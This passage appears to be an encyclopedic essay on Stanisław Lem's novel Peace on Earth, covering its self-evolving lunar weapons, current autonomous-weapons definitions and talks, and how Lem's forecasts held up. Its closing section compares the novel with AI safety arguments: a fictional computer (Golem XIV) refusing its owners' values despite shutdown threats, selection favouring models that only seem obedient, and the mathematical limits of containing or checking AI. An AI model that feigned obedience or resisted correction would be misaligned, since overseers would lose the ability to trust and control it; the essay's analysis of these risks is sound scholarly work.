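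The parallel is inexact because an accident divided Tichy against his will, while the powers chose their own division and wrote it into law. His hemispheres also share a body, so neither can win a fight without getting hurt. When he buys the right hemisphere the cake it wanted, both hemispheres dislike the liquorice in it. With Tarantoga's help, Tichy eventually learns to communicate with his right hemisphere, but by then the information is of little use to anyone.

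### The dust

While everyone tries to get at Tichy's memory, the danger is in dust he has carried home from the Moon. The dust is the product of necroevolution, Lem's term in *The Invincible* (1964) for a process in which machines vary, fight and survive much as living things do. Mazurkiewicz explains that the lunar weapons shrank as they improved, and that the smallest, the selenocytes or "moon cells", defeated all the others. Towards the end of the novel, a character tells Tichy that he must have brought back their larvae or spores. These multiplied and became active only when they reached a certain concentration. The Earth's computers stop working and lose the information in them.

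Some species of bacteria similarly begin to glow or release toxins only when enough of them are present, which biologists call quorum sensing. Such a threshold leaves very little time for a warning. To use invented figures, if the dust started as one grain, doubled in number every day and became active at about a trillion grains, it would reach that threshold in 40 days. A week earlier, there would be less than 1 percent of that amount, and it would have done no damage.

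Like the atomic cloud in Lem's essay, the dust becomes a weapon only on arrival, but that doesn't mean anyone aimed it. Kirkus Reviews writes that the lunar weapons "used" Tichy to mount an invasion. Mazurkiewicz writes that the selenocytes take control of human civilisation, as do the tiny guardian machines in Lem's previous Tichy novel, *Wizja lokalna* (1982), which watch people and step in to prevent violence. But the selenocytes only wreck computers, which leaves nobody in control. According to TV Tropes, the selenocytes don't appear to be sentient, reproduce only to a limited extent, and ignore living things and older technology.

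Their history can explain this selectiveness without any plan. On the Moon they had only other machines to fight. Dust that was good at disabling electronic rivals would keep disabling electronics on Earth and leave a cow or a steam engine alone. The swarm in *The Invincible* is also selective, attacking the human crews only when they threaten it. According to Mazurkiewicz, a spaceship's crew could make itself safe only by destroying the whole planet. The crew decides against this and leaves the swarm where it is, whereas Tichy brings the dust back to Earth.

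The Agency took great care to stop information from leaking but, as far as the story shows, much less care to keep out lunar matter. When Earth warned Tichy not to land, the concern was his own safety. NASA was more careful in 1969. It quarantined the first Apollo crews for three weeks and exposed mice, fish and plants to their samples, in case the Moon had germs. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harming the Earth's environment by bringing in extraterrestrial matter. But Lem's dust would have passed NASA's tests, because it does nothing to mice and might well have stayed inactive through the quarantine.

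Using remotes is the only real precaution, whether or not the Agency sees it that way, and Tichy abandons it because he is angry, can't find a manual and doesn't want the robots to have his machine. The lunar weapons are autonomous, but they reach Earth through a human acting on his own initiative, whereas a remote that only followed commands would have stayed on the Moon.

Readers disagree about whether this is a catastrophe. Hitzges considers the contact with the Moon a blessing for the Earth and the novel one of Lem's last with a positive outcome. Schellenberg finds the novel almost Luddite, since Lem wonders whether people might be better off without the technology that gives their irrationality such scope. But Schellenberg adds that the ending is itself satirical.

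The losses are enormous in a world that has automated nearly all its work and let schooling decay. One character says that the higher anyone had climbed with computers, the deeper he fell, which suggests that poor countries suffer less than rich ones. Lem had already destroyed a civilisation's records in *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1961), in which a microbe eats the world's paper. That loss has no obvious benefit, but in *Peace on Earth* the dust also removes the machines any new arms race would need, so the disaster does more for disarmament than the treaty did.

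The resulting peace might not last. The selenocytes do not affect old technology, and people fought both world wars almost entirely without computers. The powers could make rifles and artillery again, though they would first have to build new arms factories because they have sent theirs to the Moon.

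## How the book is used in debates on autonomous weapons and AI control

*Peace on Earth* has had little visible influence on debates about autonomous weapons or AI. One roboticist has reviewed it in detail. Other writers who draw on Lem mostly cite his 1983 essay or a different book.

### Who cites Lem, and for what

The roboticist Robin Murphy recommends the novel on Robohub to readers who want to learn about swarms and remote operation. Murphy prefers it to Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), a story about military robots that shares many of its themes. Murphy finds Lem's ever smaller robots thought-provoking but notes that he does not address how they would get power and communicate.

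Murphy's main technical objection is that a suit that senses Tichy's movements would not be enough to control the remote that becomes a dachshund. Lem assumes the suit could control any body, but a dog's legs move differently from a person's, and its eyes are close to the ground. Operators tire quickly even when a robot has human shape and size, and humanoids in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition, often needed several operators each. Tichy would need an AI system to translate his intentions into a dog's movements, which Murphy calls an open research question. That system would make the remote partly autonomous, so the Agency would be using one independent machine to inspect others.

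Yuxi Liu's website reprints Lem's essay with the extract from chapter II, under a subtitle that says Lem's imaginary book "predicts" the drone warfare of this century. Marginal Revolution's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw drones* (2026) quotes the essay's passages on synsects and microarmies. Neither site argues for the comparison. The quoted passages describe titanium worms and building blocks that fuse into a war machine on the battlefield, and these are not much like today's drones. Culture.pl goes further, claiming that the novel's tiny automata are slowly becoming reality.

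In online discussions of an AI arms race, commenters have quoted a speech from Lem's detective novel *The Investigation* (1959). The speaker predicts that once bombs and missiles reach their limits, the powers will compete over the brains that command them. Nobody can improve a human brain, so each side builds a strategic computer. A computer that looks ten moves ahead beats one that looks eight or nine ahead, so both sides must keep enlarging their machines, and a parliament that stops to debate the cost lets the enemy get ahead. The speaker advises reaching an agreement, whatever it takes. One commenter took the lesson to be that the only winning move is not to play, and another replied that agreement is something different. Unlike a decision to stop racing, an agreement requires the other side's consent.

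Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, cite a 1961 novel by Lem, evidently *Return from the Stars*. They describe the novel's "little black box", which foresees everyday dangers and steps in to prevent them, and ask whether such a machine is possible. The MIT Press Reader's *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* credits *The Invincible* with foreseeing artificial life.

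Arms control specialists have reached some of Lem's ideas in other ways. The Foresight Institute's *Facing up to military nanotechnology* presents a 2006 book in which the German physicist Jürgen Altmann expects robots smaller than a millimetre, some of them hybrids with insects or rats. Altmann bases this forecast on how far engineers could shrink sensors, motors and propulsion. Englert and his co-authors thank Altmann for comments on their draft, but that is a weak link between Lem and arms control.

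Crogan's *Visions of Swarming Robots* examines American plans for swarms inspired by animals, in which people supervise the mission while the machines manoeuvre on their own. Crogan objects that such plans leave killing to an intelligence that perceives and reacts but can't reflect on what it is doing. Lem's wasp has the same limitation, but the military historians in his essay consider it an advantage in a soldier.

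### What counts as an autonomous weapon today

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and point out that it covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar, all of which armies have had for decades. A 2026 definition from the UN expert group in Geneva adds that the weapon must be able to attack in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people.

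Narrower definitions can be convenient for governments. In 2017, Britain's Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) lists existing sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome among weapons that can operate without a human in the loop. It adds that no weapon has anything like moral agency, and that a person still decides to switch each one on.

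Lem's synsects easily meet the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, but a landmine also meets it. The lunar weapons differ because machines also design them, and neither the American nor the UN definition depends on who designed the weapon. A treaty based on these definitions would cover only the removal of people from the fighting, which is the first half of what Lem called unhumanization.

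There is no treaty on autonomous weapons yet. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week of negotiations in Geneva ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," which is also Lem's argument about arms talks. But no new invention overtook these talks. The weapons convention under which they took place has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia blocked formal negotiations.

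By the activists' account, armed drones that strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

### How the forecast has held up

The essay forecast billion-dollar aircraft, with only 20 to 25 new ones for each superpower. The B-2 bomber came close to this, as the United States built only 21, at about $2 billion each including development. But the B-2 did not start a general trend, since by 2025 the manufacturer of the F-35 fighter had delivered more than a thousand to the US and its allies.

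Lem was right that cheap machines would threaten expensive ones. In Ukraine, drones costing a few hundred dollars destroy tanks worth millions. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at several air bases. Shooting down an Iranian-designed Shahed drone with a Patriot interceptor breaks the novel's rule that a warhead shouldn't cost much more than its target. The interceptor costs about $4 million and the drone perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, so the defender spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker.

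The war in Ukraine has also partly confirmed Lem's argument that weapons would become autonomous. He expected this to happen because nuclear strikes would cut them off from headquarters. In Ukraine, jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, and some drones now steer themselves over the last stretch to the target. But Lem didn't consider that armies might restore the connection. Both armies also fly drones that a human pilot controls through kilometres of glass fibre, which nobody can jam.

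Lem was wrong about poor countries, at least so far. In the novel, those that can't automate have to "sit quietly in the corner", but Geopolitic.ro (2024) describes how the war is speeding up the development of cheap, mass-produced military robots by states and groups with little money or technology.

Swarms are at an early stage. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but these were drones and boats, not artificial insects. Microscopic weapons that reproduce themselves don't exist. One difficulty is that tiny weapons can carry very little. If engineers shrink a drone that carries a one-kilogram charge to a hundredth of its size in every dimension, its volume falls to a millionth and it can carry about a milligram. An army would need a million such drones to deliver the same charge. Lem answers that tiny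 weapons needn't carry much if they get inside an engine or a gun, but they would still have to find their target and fly to it in the wind.

It is too early to count the missing synsects as a failure, because the essay places the breakthrough in insect neurology in the middle of the twenty-first century. Some of its earlier dates have passed. In the essay, genetically engineered bacteria replace microchips around the end of the twentieth century, but factories still make microchips. Lem dates missiles that find their own targets after launch to the 1990s, although an Exocet missile of roughly this kind had hit a British destroyer in 1982, the year before the essay came out.

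Lem's largest error so far concerns AI. In the essay, he dismissed programs that hold "stupid conversations with not-too-bright people" and expected progress to come from artificial instinct instead. The greatest advances have come from large general models, which most people use through conversation. Lem's idea fits the weapons themselves better, since the software that keeps a drone on its target for the last few hundred metres needs no general intelligence. But that software draws little on the study of insects, and *Warfare* notes that much the same computer vision goes into self-driving cars, so civilian companies advance military technology without intending to.

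Lem had earlier predicted something closer to what happened. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes passages from *Summa technologiae* (1964) in which Lem expects machine intelligence to come from a "black box" whose inner workings nobody designed or understands. Lem saw promise in perceptrons, simple forerunners of today's neural networks. Brown calls this astounding, and it is impressive. But Lem made several different predictions, with ever larger brains in the speech in *The Investigation*, trained black boxes in *Summa* and artificial instinct in the 1983 essay, so he had a good chance of getting one right.

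### Swirski's case against the prophet

In *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet*, the literary scholar Swirski (2022) makes much the same objection to reading Lem as a futurologist. He compares the method to spraying a distant target with an inaccurate rifle and an endless supply of bullets. Some will hit, and admirers later remember only those. Swirski thinks that anyone who wants to prove they can predict the future should publish a list of definite claims with deadlines, which Lem never did.

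Swirski also finds plain mistakes. *The Futurological Congress* has an 800-storey skyscraper that reaches the stratosphere, which starts at least ten kilometres up, so each storey would have to be at least 12.5 metres high. *Return from the Stars* gives 11001000 as the binary form of 5,000, when it is 200. *The Magellan Nebula* (1955), which Lem liked to say had foreseen modern data storage, dates the invention to the twenty-seventh century, although compact discs arrived within thirty years of the novel.

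Some of this criticism is unfair. Swirski opens with an Argentine company that clones polo horses and says its absence from Lem's books shows how absurd it is to credit him with predicting cloning. But a forecast can be right about a technology without naming the firms that will use it. The invented planets in Lem's novels aren't failed predictions either, since nobody took them for predictions. Swirski is right, though, to object to citing only the predictions that came true. That objection applies to Marginal Revolution, whose extracts leave out the cloud of plutonium that assembles itself over a city.

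Lem told Swirski in 1992 that he was less interested in predicting the future than in mapping the conceptual limits of science and technology. If so, it is more useful to ask whether the reasoning in *Peace on Earth* holds for machines unlike those in the novel than whether its predictions were accurate.

### Comparisons with arguments about AI safety

In Lem's story *Golem XIV*, the US military tries to instil its values in a superintelligent computer, which says it has no interest in American supremacy, even when its owners threaten to dismantle it. Brown describes this as a refusal to be "aligned", meaning made to pursue the goals its developers intended. Unlike Golem, which understands the values it rejects, the lunar weapons escape their makers' control by losing whatever doesn't help them to win.

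The other parallels are interpretation, because the arguments come from people writing about AI, not Lem. One parallel is competitive pressure. Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), an interview with Kristian Rönn, is about how competition drives harmful behaviour even when it threatens long-term stability. According to *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, scholars have sometimes modelled arms races as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The essay also describes verification as a historical weak point of nuclear arms control.

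A made-up example shows why verification matters. Suppose two states each receive 3 points a year while both hold back, and 2 while both race. A state that races secretly gets 4 a year until the other finds out and starts racing too. Each state values next year's points at 80 percent of this year's. If both hold back forever, each state's total is worth 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15 points. Cheating is worth 14.9 points if the other side finds out after three years, but 15.9 if it takes four. In this example, the agreement lasts only if inspectors detect cheating within three years.

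The states in Lem's novel have no inspectors, and their agreement holds because none of them knows whether it is ahead. AI companies can't copy this arrangement because they have to test their models to sell them, so they know at least roughly what they have built.

The novel's account of selection resembles the argument of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues that competition will push companies and armies to hand more and more work to AI, and that the AI systems that spread will be the ones best at gaining influence, not the ones best for people. Such selection requires systems to vary, pass on their traits and differ in success, and the lunar machines meet all three conditions. But on the Moon success means only winning fights. On Earth, developers decide which models to copy, and customers drop a model that ignores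 their instructions, so selection partly favors obedience. It also favors models that only seem obedient, if testers can't tell the difference.

The step at which Lem's computers begin to design weapons also has a counterpart in AI safety. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes a much earlier fictional version, John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), in which a people set a thinking machine to make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after them so well that they decline, and it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again. Unlike Good's machines, which become more intelligent with each generation, Lem's become simpler, and the dust that finally ruins the Earth's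 computers has no plan. People who watch only for growing intelligence would miss this kind of danger.

Lem's Moon can also stand for containment, the attempt to keep a dangerous AI system where it can't do harm. Englert and his co-authors show that inspecting a machine's program can't always reveal whether the machine is dangerous. In their example, an engineer of doubtful character has written the software for a railway switch, and a robot must decide whether the program could ever send a trolley into a group of workmen. The robot can read all the code, but no general method always gives the right answer.

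The argument rests on Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it won't. The checker would be wrong about that program either way. For the same reason, no program can always determine whether another will ever reach a particular instruction, such as the one that throws the switch. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) similarly concludes that there are mathematical limits to using one AI system to guarantee that another will never cause a catastrophe.

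These results concern every possible program, so engineers can avoid the problem by using only programs simple enough to check. Nobody could impose that restriction, though, on machines that redesign themselves out of sight. A perfect checker wouldn't have helped Tichy either, because he carried the dust home without knowing it was there. The powers in the novel could have forbidden all travel to the Moon, since they needed nothing from it unless war threatened. Developers can't seal off an AI system so completely, because it is useful only if people can get answers out of it.
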